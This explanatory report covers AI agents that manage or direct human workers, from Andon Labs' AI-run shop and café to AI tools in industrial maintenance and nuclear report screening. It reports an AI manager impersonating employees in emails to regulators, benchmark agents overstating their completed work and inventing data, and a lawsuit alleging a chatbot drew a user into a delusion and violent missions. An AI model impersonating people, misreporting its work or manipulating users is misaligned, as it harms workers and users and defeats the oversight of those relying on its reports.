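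Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that the AI agent Luna ran the termination process and informed the worker. The claim that Luna informed the worker seems to be wrong. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna advised that the dismissal should happen in a conversation, and a person held that conversation. Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Its co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune in June that the company's AI-run businesses had no human decision-makers, which was not true of this decision.

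Luna's smaller instructions better show how much control it had. Barmann reports that the worker asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to a store, and Luna ordered them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. A colleague told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity".

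So an agent can hold the title of manager and still have trouble getting a worker to stay in the building. That is mildly reassuring, but Andon Labs arranged things in a way that made disobedience cheap. It formally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay, so that, in its words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Someone whose next shift did depend on the agent might be less relaxed about ignoring it. (Experiments on obedience are a better guide here than one unpunctual employee.)

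Luna's memory is the more practical concern. For months, Luna managed people without applying a rule it had written, and it recovered the rule only because people told it to look. In a shop, the result was lateness. If the forgotten rule had been about who may use a ladder, nobody would have noticed a problem until the wrong person climbed one.

### Mona and the eggs

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona read the lease, drew up a list of tasks, advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, and hired two baristas. Mona sends them instructions over Slack at any hour. People supplied the lease and a budget of about $21,000. The baristas make and serve the coffee, and they know that their manager is an AI.

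In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, "until they pointed out the eggs would likely explode" (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). No eggs were put in the oven, and nobody got hurt.

This is the clearest published example of workers stopping an unsafe idea from an AI manager, but the circumstances made it easier for them. Mona made a suggestion and did not insist. Only one step was dangerous, and the workers who would have carried it out knew enough about kitchens to see the danger. They also had plenty of evidence that Mona's judgement was poor, and had started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf in view of the customers for its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. Workers who think their AI manager is ridiculous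 will probably check its instructions more carefully than workers who are used to seeing it get things right.

Mona also missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times, which led to emergency grocery orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and according to PYMNTS, a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. He lost only a morning, but the case shows how a reasonable task can cause harm when it has to be done at a bad time. Refusing would not have solved the problem, because the food was already on its way.

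Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated purchases to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past", Petersson said (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Extra napkins are a storage problem, but such forgetting would matter more if the agent had to remember which of two doors it had already asked somebody to close.

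Mona also wrote to people who had never agreed to take part. It applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit and attached a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made mistakes with suppliers, it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that such experiments waste outsiders' time, and argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects other people. That approval step would have caught the sketch, but it probably wouldn't catch an order that looked sensible and was based on the same ignorance of the site, unless the person approving it had been there.

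PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Knowing who is giving an order is one of the few protections a worker has, and impersonation undermines it. A barista who distrusts Mona may well follow a message that seems to come from a colleague.

Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that Swedish labour authorities had inspected the café and that it passed. Such an inspection can establish that a workplace meets the rules on the day, but it does not test what the manager will order later.

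### Paying drivers to close car doors

The Andon Labs businesses are experiments, and their agents improvise. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has a much more routine arrangement that is closer to how software will probably direct most people.

A Waymo car cannot drive off with a door open, and passengers sometimes walk away without closing theirs. In February 2026, a DoorDash delivery driver in Atlanta posted a screenshot of an offer of $6.25 to drive less than a mile to a Waymo car and close its door, with another $5 once the door was closed. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed that they were running a pilot in which DoorDash notifies drivers near a stranded car.

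The software decides very little in this case. The car detects an open door, and the dispatch system offers somebody nearby a fixed job, closing the door so the car can leave. People at the two companies chose the task, the price and the conditions beforehand. The driver who takes the job knows the client, the task and the reason for it, and can see at a glance whether a bag strap or a hand is in the way.

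This is a full work order, and it doesn't require a clever agent. It is safe because the system can instruct the worker to do only one thing, which the worker fully understands. Bengt and Mona, by contrast, could issue almost any instruction, and the people who set them up learned what those instructions were mostly by watching.

Unlike the work in the shops, the door job frees a heavy machine to move once the worker finishes. The risk is small with a parked taxi, because the car has sensors for people standing around it. In a factory, one of the most dangerous moments in any maintenance job is when a worker's report lets equipment start again.

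### An alert at a school

In the cases that have put people in real danger, the AI systems did not issue work orders. The most instructive case began with a bag of crisps.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. A gun-detection system made by Omnilert, which analysed video from the school's cameras, flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no gun; he had been holding an empty crisp packet.

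The software flagged an image that might show a gun, and people were supposed to decide what to do about it. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon, according to a letter the school's principal wrote to families. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and officers drove to the school.

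Unlike a work order, an alert doesn't specify a job or assign anyone to do it. The police chose their response under their own rules, so it would be wrong to say that an AI sent armed officers after a teenager. Omnilert said that its process had worked as intended, and in a narrow sense it had, because the software referred the alert for a human check and someone carried out that check.

The reviewer's decision to cancel was correct, but it protected nobody because it did not reach the person who was about to act. Work orders can fail in the same way. If a supervisor withdraws an unsafe job in the software while a technician is already walking to the machine with a printed copy, the technician will still do the job, even though the approval record correctly shows that it was withdrawn.

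### A lawsuit about a chatbot

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google in a federal court in California over his son's death by suicide in October 2025. The case is pending, and everything in the next paragraph is an allegation from the complaint.

Over several weeks of conversation, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Gavalas into the delusion that it was a conscious being that loved him and needed rescuing. In late September 2025 it sent him on missions in the real world. For one, he drove to a storage site near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini told him to stage a catastrophic accident that would leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home.

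Google has responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, that it told Gavalas it was an AI, and that it referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can give a warning in one message and return to the story in the next.

If the allegations are true, the AI system gave Gavalas a purpose, a place and a target, and he provided the car and weapons and went willingly. He knew that the errand was violent, so he was not an unwitting worker in the usual sense, but he did not know that the robot, the truck and the whole reason for the trip were fictional. The main reason he did not attack a stranger seems to be that the road near the airport was empty.

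The Gemini case involved a conversation, with no job listing, no payment and no record that a supervisor or platform could have checked. It also depended on a deep attachment that built up over weeks. A technician who receives an order through a maintenance queue has no such bond with whoever wrote it, so the case is poor evidence of how hired workers would react to a violent instruction. It is more relevant to the old assumption that an AI would need money or blackmail to get a person to do something dangerous, because Gemini used neither, according to the complaint.

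### Whether anyone has been injured

Researchers have seen AI models choose harmful actions in simulations, but as of early December 2026 there is no public report of a work order from an AI agent causing an injury. The closest documented case is the suggestion about the eggs, which the baristas turned down.

The few recorded cases give little assurance that AI systems can direct workers safely. They are largely shops and a café that Andon Labs set up, where the work is light and the workers know they are part of an experiment. If an AI system's instructions led to an injury elsewhere, its role might also go unrecognised. A report on a fall from a ladder will usually cover the ladder, the floor and the worker's training, and an investigator would have little reason to ask whether a person or a program wrote the work order.

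## Automated work orders in maintenance systems

Software has issued work orders in factories, hospitals and power stations for decades. If a pump needs fresh oil every six months, for example, the maintenance management system creates a work order when the oil change is due. But people made almost all the decisions that required reading or judgement, such as what a fault report meant and how soon someone should look at it. Vendors now sell AI agents that make these decisions too.

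### A worn pump, step by step

Suppose a pump in a factory's cooling system has a worn bearing, and the factory uses Maximo, IBM's maintenance management system.

Traditionally, maintenance staff learned of a faulty bearing when an operator heard the noise or a vibration reading passed a limit that an engineer had set. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents for manufacturing, describes software that combines vibration, sound, infrared and log data to find the cause of a fault, and inspection robots that create their own work orders. Simpler tools are already on sale. ServiceNow's *Using agentic AI in Now Assist for Field Service Management (FSM)* (2026) lists an agent that creates a work order from text or an image, so a technician could photograph a pump and let the agent fill in the form.

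The request then needs a problem code and a priority, which a planner or supervisor used to choose after reading it. IBM's *Maximo AI Service* can recommend problem codes and values for other fields, and search for similar past orders. A person can overrule these suggestions, but a planner with two hundred requests to get through will probably accept most of them.

The job plan comes next, with the steps, tools and spare parts. A planner who knew the pump used to write this. IBM's demonstration *Maximo Agentic Solution* includes an agent that reads the description of a job, works out which materials it needs, checks the stock and updates the order. Oracle's *AI Agent* documentation describes a similar tool for generating and updating maintenance orders. Technicians tend to notice mistakes with parts, because a wrong bearing, for example, won't fit.

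Approval gives the supervisor a chance to stop the job. A new order in Maximo usually starts as "waiting for approval", and according to IBM's *Work order statuses*, work can begin once the order is approved. But an order waiting for approval can also go directly to in progress, completed or closed, according to a list from IBM's support staff. A factory that wants a supervisor to see every order has to enforce this itself, for instance by limiting who can change the status.

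An older IBM add-on, the Maximo Work Order Advisor, predicted whether a repair order was likely to be closed or cancelled and recommended approving or rejecting it on that basis. It predicted what people usually did with such orders, which may have little to do with whether a particular pump needs repair. If supervisors had cancelled a dozen orders for noisy but harmless pumps, the software might well recommend rejecting an order for a noisy pump that was about to fail.

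A scheduler then picks a time when the technician, the parts and the pump are all available. One agent in IBM's demonstration checks the weather at the job's location and schedules or delays the work by itself. Finding out whether the factory can spare the pump is harder than looking up the weather. Maximo has a separate status for orders that must wait until the plant is in a suitable condition, but an agent can rely on that status only if somebody keeps it up to date.

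Before anyone opens the pump, a person responsible for the area normally issues a permit to work and makes sure the pump is isolated. This may be the only step before the repair that requires someone to look at the equipment in person.

After replacing a pump bearing, a technician records what they found and marks the job complete, and a supervisor closes the order. IBM consultants offer a service that analyses completed orders and recommends failure codes where technicians left them out. A failure code identifies what was wrong with the pump, and here a model would recommend it from the paperwork alone.

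### Permission to change the record

Most of these tools make suggestions or fill in forms. Maximo 9.2 brought a larger change in 2026. The previous version's AI assistant could find orders but "cannot automate tasks or create or edit data", according to IBM's *Using the AI assistant*. IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant* describes the new assistant as a "digital coworker" that plans and completes multi-step tasks. Customers can also connect outside agents through an MCP server, and a typed request is enough to change the status of a work order, create a follow-up order or open a service request. Customers can turn their own automation scripts into more tools for the agent.

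Because the system also allows status changes, an agent could write an order for the pump and then approve it, or close the order before anyone had touched the pump. Whether it can do so in a particular factory depends on the permissions it has there. IBM writes that the new version helps organisations reduce manual effort and make better decisions, but gives no measurements.

ServiceNow's *Create work order AI agent* has fairly cautious default settings. It has no triggers, so it starts only when somebody asks it to, and its long-term memory is off. An administrator can change both settings. If a trigger is added, an event in the system could lead to a work order that nobody requested.

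The same page gives the agent the data-access role "wm_agent", the role for field technicians. This sensibly limits the agent to what a technician can do in the records, but it could also make the history harder to interpret. A maintenance system normally stores the account behind each change, so if an agent works through a technician's account, the technician's name may appear beside a decision that no person made.

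This kind of documentation shows what customers can turn on, but not how many have. A company worried about its pumps could keep its agents on read-only access for years.

### Why an order in the queue carries more weight than a gig job

Technicians who work from the maintenance system's work order queue can enter a pump room that a stranger hired on RentAHuman could not, and they know how to take the pump apart.

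A work order also carries the employer's authority. A technician who turns down an approved order has to explain why to a supervisor, whereas a gig worker can ignore a strange listing. Technicians have little reason to wonder who wrote an order, because they have always received orders from planners they rarely meet and orders that the system generates on a schedule. Their training offers some protection, since they may see at once that a job makes no sense for the equipment.

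The greatest difference is that a closed maintenance order stays in the pump's history, where the next technician, the planner and perhaps an insurer will treat it as fact. A listing on a task platform has no further use once the client pays.

AI systems use this history too. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) built an agent that draws on several years of orders and alerts to recommend and predict new work on chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. They had real data from 11 chillers, but the old orders lacked proper labels, and the descriptions were full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. So they used language models and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the orders with them. *Plant Memory* (2026) has a similar aim for maintenance orders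 in software from SAP, another large vendor.

An agent that predicts maintenance from a machine's history can carry an old mistake forward. If the history wrongly lists a new bearing in March, the agent is unlikely to propose another in June, whatever condition the real bearing is in.

### Harm without a dangerous instruction

A wrong entry can therefore hurt somebody even if every instruction that anyone receives is safe.

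Suppose a technician writes that the bearing "is in", meaning that it has arrived in the store, and the agent closes the order as complete. The pump keeps running with the worn bearing. When an operator reports the noise again, the planner sees a repair from last week and assumes that the new part is settling in. This false closure is worse than having no record, because it leads the planner to dismiss the noise. If the order had stayed open, the planner would have known that the bearing was still worn.

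A lowered priority is harder to spot because the order still exists and lists the right pump, the right parts and a sensible plan. But it waits behind other jobs until the pump's bearing fails. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know how fast the bearing is wearing out and how long the queue is, and the order may not include either.

If an agent cancels an inspection, the cancellation may go unnoticed. An operator may ask what happened to the bearing order because a noise prompted it, but the yearly test of a safety valve is prompted only by a calendar date. If an agent removes that test, no machine sounds different, and the valve may well keep working for years before it is needed.

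Routine tidying of work orders can have the same effect, as when an agent took the order for the shelf's wall bracket to be a duplicate. IBM's consultants offer software that finds and resolves duplicate orders for the same fault, which should prevent much wasted effort. But an order to replace a bearing and an order to test the alarm on that bearing will share a pump number and much of their wording, so they would be easy to mistake for duplicates.

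A single status change can also affect several work orders. According to IBM's *Status of actions*, when a Maximo user changes the status of an "action" record, the change also applies to eligible work orders beneath it that inherit status changes. Nobody can change the status of an action record after it is closed, which protects the history from tampering but also prevents anyone from reversing a mistaken closure.

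A permit to work controls the dangers of a job that is about to start, so it does not protect against any of these errors, which are dangerous because the job never starts.

### How agents perform on maintenance tests

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of AI agents on this kind of work. Its 141 tasks are set in a simulation of a data centre's cooling equipment, with four chillers and two air-handling units. The agents receive 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. The tasks, which took 18 months to develop with reliability engineers, include finding past failures, forecasting sensor values and grouping work orders so that one visit can deal with several.

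Some tasks have a plausible but wrong answer. In one, the agent is asked to forecast how much energy Chiller 9 will use in a certain week. The chiller was off in the days before, so the records show zero power. The agent fails if it gives a plausible number instead of saying that the data does not support a forecast.

A language model grades each attempt on whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and checked its result. Patel and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of four human experts on 40 tasks and found reasonable agreement, with a kappa of 0.62 for task completion. The grades can be used to rank agents roughly, but small differences in score don't mean much.

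OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks when it could decide on each step after seeing the result of the last. It completed 38% when it had to plan every step in advance, and no model exceeded 46% that way. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick improved from 59% to 66% once the specialised agents it directed could ask for clarification. Two smaller models handled most sensor questions well but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks. All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current agents would perform.

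In 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues counted 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. They report this as 23.8%, which seems to be a share of the newly identified kinds of failure; as a share of all runs, it would be about 14%. The agents were misreporting their own analysis, and none of them was closing an order for a physical repair. Still, an agent that reports unfinished analysis as finished is poorly suited to deciding when a repair is complete.

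Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, found invented equipment numbers, miscounted events and made-up sensor readings among the failures on the same test. An invented equipment number in a work order is a hazard because it may belong to a nearby pump, and the technician may then service a healthy machine. If no pump has that number, the technician will come back and ask.

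To address this, the two researchers put the data in a knowledge graph, a database that stores the links between equipment, sensors and orders. The language model only writes the query, and the database does the counting. This raised GPT-4's score from 65% to 82–83%. The researchers work for a company with its own graph database, so they have an interest in the result, but their explanation is plausible because databases are good at counting. The original data did not show which machines depend on which others, so the researchers had to add those links themselves.

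Newer models do better. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 99 tasks about engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and batteries, and gives agents 39 tools through MCP. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks, and the older Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. These results are from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

Li and colleagues compare these scores with an accuracy of about 85%, which they say industrial studies typically cite as necessary for an agent to work unsupervised. That threshold is surprisingly low, since an agent that handled a thousand orders a month would get 150 of them wrong. Most of those errors would probably be harmless, but an average doesn't show whether any would be harmful.

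Most of the failures in *PHMForge* came from agents calling the right tools in the wrong order, which happened in 23% of the runs. In a repair, the wrong order could lead a technician to open a pump before somebody cuts its power. However, the benchmark tested the order of steps in an analysis, and an agent that loads its data too late might still write a repair plan in the right order. The completion rate also fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when agents went from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. If a factory tests an agent on one type of machine, the result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform on another.

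A competition based on AssetOpsBench gives a further reason for caution about scores. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered and 11 received a full ranking. All teams had to use the same Llama 3 model. One track tested planning and the other tested execution. The best public planning score was 72.73%, or 8 of 11 tasks.

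On the execution track, public scores did not predict scores on 11 hidden tasks about other kinds of equipment. The correlation was −0.13, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and the public leader fell from 8 tasks to 5. With only 13 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45, so this is decent evidence that public scores are not very reliable, though only weak evidence that they are worthless. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should rank agents by how well their test results carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

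The same paper also covers Condition Insight, an agent that IBM sells with Maximo. The agent reads work orders and sensor data, explains a machine's condition and recommends corrective action. Its ratings agreed with those of a separate set of fixed rules 68% of the time at first, and 91% after its developers constrained the prompts more tightly. That is a large gain for little work, but agreement with the rules shows accuracy only to the extent that the rules are accurate.

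Researchers have begun to test directly for some of the errors that matter most in automated work orders. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends AssetOpsBench to power transformers and presents software that writes new tasks, including some in which the agent must predict the next type of work order. The software can also write tasks that a good agent should decline to answer because the equipment number is invalid or there is too little evidence.

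### Screening reports at nuclear plants

Lowering the priority of a real fault is the error with the best data from actual plants, because the US nuclear industry has used software to sort fault reports for years. Staff at a nuclear plant write a condition report whenever they find something wrong, from a broken office chair to a leak or broken piping (Reuters Events, *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*). Each plant produces hundreds of these reports a week, and dozens of people review them, according to R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*.

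The Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* notes that plants must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality". Reviewers pick these out of the reports and decide how urgent each one is. Screening is slow and partly subjective, so reviewers make mistakes. MIRACLE, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, uses machine learning to read the reports and automate much of the work.

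Such tools predate current AI agents. The American Nuclear Society (2020) announced a session with demonstrations by utilities that were already using AI to screen and generate work orders. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has published guidance on automating the process, with contributors from several large utilities. In a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Ma, Bao and colleagues (2022) reviewed how AI could use operating experience from nuclear plants.

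Slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2024) compare the decisions of software and plant staff on 1,945 reports.

| | Software: adverse to quality | Software: not adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: adverse to quality | 478 | 199 |
| Staff: not adverse | 23 | 1,245 |

The software and the staff agreed on 89% of the reports, but most reports were about minor matters, on which agreement is easy. Staff classified 677 reports as adverse to quality, and the software put 199 of these, or 29%, in the lower category. It moved only 23 reports the other way. If the software had decided alone, the conditions in those 199 reports would have lost their status as adverse to quality without any technician receiving a strange instruction.

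The software's error rate may not be 29%, because the staff may have been overcautious in some of the 199 cases. The slides also present the comparison as an example of how AI could help with inspections. A disagreement shows an inspector which report deserves a second look. Developers can usually set such software to flag more reports, though this also causes more false alarms. The same software could be useful as a second reader of reports but dangerous if it were the only one.

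Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimated that AI could save $14.5 million per reactor unit per year by automating 131 steps in work management, from screening to execution and beyond. The estimate includes AI functions "whether developed or yet to be developed", so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) still treated work management automation as an emerging technology and described discussions with a large utility about the obstacles to it.

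Over half of the projected saving comes from planning, where AI would cut $7.72 million of the $7.79 million yearly cost and leave almost no human planning. Planners are expensive partly because they know things that nobody entered in the system, such as that the standby pump has already been taken apart.

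## How separately safe jobs combine into an accident

On 6 July 1988, operators on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a standby pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve. Starting the pump set off explosions and fires that killed 167 men in the world's biggest offshore oil disaster.

No AI system was involved in that accident, and nobody meant any harm. The same is true of the door plug that came off an Alaska Airlines flight in 2024 and of an overdose at a San Francisco hospital in 2013. But these accidents are well documented, and they show how people can each do a sensible job and together produce a dangerous result.

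### Two jobs on one pump

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry that sat for 180 days. Most of the wreckage was on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so Cullen relied heavily on witnesses and could identify only the most likely cause. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) retells the findings for chemical engineers. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), by CCPS, an American centre for process safety, condenses Cullen's report.

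Piper Alpha separated condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane, from its gas and pumped it into the pipeline that carried its oil ashore. It had two pumps for this, one on duty and one on standby. On 6 July, pump B was running and pump A was out of service for two jobs.

One job was maintenance on the coupling between pump A and its motor. Workers had isolated the pump for this job but had not begun the maintenance. The other job was to test the pump's pressure relief valve. Workers had removed the valve and almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a plate that bolts over the end. Each job had its own permit to work, and neither permit included a reference to the other.

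The valve belonged one floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to the side, so someone standing at the pump could not easily see that it was missing.

When the day shift ended, the valve had not been put back. The workers decided to finish the next day instead of working overtime. Their supervisor suspended the permit and handed it in without telling the operators how far the job had got. At the shift handover, people discussed the pump maintenance but not the valve, and nobody had entered the valve job in the control room or maintenance logs.

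The night shift could have looked for the permit, but it would have been hard to find. According to Macleod and Richardson, the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, so anyone checking for all the work on pump A would have had to search each trade's permits.

At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. Marsh (2023) writes in *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* that the operators were under pressure because liquid levels were rising and the platform faced a shutdown. They knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that the maintenance had not begun. Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable, on that information, to consider bringing pump A back into service.

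Condensate then leaked from the flange, which workers had neither fully tightened nor tested. As little as 30 kg may have escaped over about 30 seconds before it ignited. The first explosion came at about 22:00, 15 minutes after pump B stopped.

A separate precaution made the fire harder to fight. The platform's fire pumps could suck in a diver near the intake, so the crew switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the sea. This protected the divers and did no harm unless there was a fire. On 6 July, somebody therefore had to reach the pumps to start them, but smoke and flames made that impossible. The gas pipelines destroyed the platform when they burst, and water might have delayed that. It might also have achieved little, because tests that May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the area where the fire was worst.

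Piper Alpha is an imperfect example of harmless jobs combining into an accident, because somebody left the flange loose and Cullen found that people on the platform had "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the permit procedure. Managers also had a warning in September 1987, when a rigger's death exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers. In Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister summarizes the underlying causes as failures of communication and weak management control.

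Even so, the loose flange was not dangerous while pump A was off. If the outgoing shift had mentioned the valve, the operators would probably not have started the pump.

### A door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where an emergency exit can be fitted instead.

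The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, traced the cause to four bolts that were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025). The bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards. Without them, it moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

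The bolts had been in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for repairing them, but only Boeing's staff could open the plug to let Spirit's mechanics in.

On 6 September, in the first attempt at the repair, a mechanic working for Spirit signed that the rivets had been replaced, but a Boeing inspector found they were "just painted over". Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. The error did no damage because the inspector caught it.

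Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever somebody opened a plug. The record would have listed the steps for putting everything back, including the bolts, and required an inspector to approve the result. But the instruction on when to create one ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than cases that required a record.

Somebody opened the plug on 18 September without creating the record. The one member of the door team who usually did this work was on leave. Spirit's mechanics replaced the rivets, and somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. The investigators never established who opened or closed it.

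The next day, a quality inspector gave the final approval for that part of the fuselage. She checked that every step of the rivet repair had a signature but did not look at the aircraft. By then a wall panel covered the plug, so she could not have seen the missing bolts from the cabin anyway.

Factory workers can safely open a plug on an aircraft, replace rivets, close the plug and fit a wall panel. The danger arose because nobody put the bolts back. The paperwork looked complete because there was no removal record.

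The NTSB calls opening a plug a "nonroutine" task, so this was less ordinary than the work on Piper Alpha. A search of Boeing's records found 62 earlier cases since 2018, on 28 aircraft, all with the proper paperwork. The search would have missed any plug opened without a record, so it is weak evidence that workers always did the paperwork.

### A wrong dose that passed every check

In 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old patient, who was in hospital for a colonoscopy, about 39 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. Hours after swallowing half a cup of tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).

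The order had gone through the hospital's software, a pharmacist, a robot and the nurse. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter from *The Digital Doctor* by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter, explains that a pharmacist had to approve each order for a child before it could reach a nurse. The robot then collected 38½ tablets and sent them to the ward, according to the blog Rough Type. UCSF (2011) had presented its robotic pharmacy as a way to improve patient safety.

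The nurse thought the dose looked high. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, so she scanned the barcode on the first tablet instead. The scan confirmed that the patient was supposed to get 39 tablets.

The overdose differed from Piper Alpha because a single order was wrong, and anyone who knew the usual dose could have recognised the problem without looking at any other job. It is therefore poor evidence that safe jobs can combine into an accident, though it better supports the claim that adding more checks may not help.

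The robot picked the number of tablets in the order, and the scanner compared the tablets with the order. Neither compared the order with what the patient needed. Once the pharmacist had approved the wrong dose, the machines could only repeat the mistake, and the scan made the dose look more likely to be correct. Boeing's final approval had a similar weakness, since the inspector compared one set of records with another.

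### Why one order is not enough to judge

At Piper Alpha, whether a job was dangerous depended on what other people had already done to the equipment. This can be put formally. Let *s* be the state of the equipment, and let *A*(*s*) be its state after somebody does job *A*. Two jobs conflict if:

- *A*(*s*) is safe
- *B*(*s*) is safe
- *B*(*A*(*s*)), the state after *A* and then *B*, is dangerous.

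On Piper Alpha, state *s* is when the pump is idle and its relief valve is in place. Job *A* removes the valve and covers the pipe, and job *B* restarts the pump. There are four possible states, depending on which of the jobs have been done.

| Relief valve | Pump A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Off | Safe |
| In place | Running | Safe; this is normal operation |
| Removed, flange loose | Off | Safe; the pump sends no condensate to the flange |
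| Removed, flange loose | Running | Condensate escapes and can ignite |

Only the last state is dangerous, and it takes both jobs to reach it. So the danger depends on the whole set of jobs and the state of the equipment, and it can't be attributed to either job alone.

The permit for the coupling maintenance contained the same words whether the valve was in place or not. A reviewer who has only that permit can't tell the second row from the fourth, so they must give the same answer in both. They will either approve the restart on the night of the explosion or refuse it when it is safe. More skill or a better AI model doesn't solve this. The reviewer can insist that someone check the valve first, but that means getting information from outside the permit.

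The order of the jobs can matter as much as the jobs themselves. If the workers had put the valve back before the operators restarted the pump, the platform would have kept running as normal. The operators restarted the pump first, so condensate escaped before anyone put the valve back. A list of approved jobs without times would be the same for either order.

Conflicts also become harder to find as the number of jobs grows. With 200 open work orders, there are 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Most of these involve unconnected equipment and can be ignored, but somebody has to know which equipment is connected.

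Webb describes a similar accident on an offshore oil and gas installation. A test released 97 kg of gas, about three times the amount that may have started the Piper Alpha disaster, but the gas did not ignite. Workers had earlier removed a safety valve for testing, and a small valve nearby was still open behind a plate that nobody had fully tightened.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive writes in *Shift handover* that many accidents have resulted from poor communication between shifts, and that most of these involved planned maintenance. In one accident, at the Sellafield nuclear site in 1983, a misunderstanding between shifts led to the discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea.

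These cases show that such conflicts happen, but not how often, because investigators study accidents such as a pump explosion. They have no reason to study the many nights when two suspended permits were kept in different files and nothing went wrong.

### What an agent could do better than people

An AI agent that could read every work order would have had a good chance of preventing the restart on Piper Alpha. The operators had fifteen minutes to deal with a stopped pump, and their filing system was arranged by trade. Software could have listed every open job on pump A within seconds.

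To do so, it would have needed the information that the missing valve protected pump A, since the permits did not refer to each other. If the equipment records contained that link, an ordinary database search would have been enough. But such links are often missing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, for example, had to add them to the AssetOpsBench data.

The door plug case is a better argument for using an AI agent, because the warning signs were in informal messages. Boeing's staff used a separate tracking tool to follow up on the rivet repair. On 17 September, somebody wrote there that any removal would need a removal record first. An entry the next morning read "door is being opened by mechanic". The official production system contained no removal record, and messages in the tracking tool did not count as production records.

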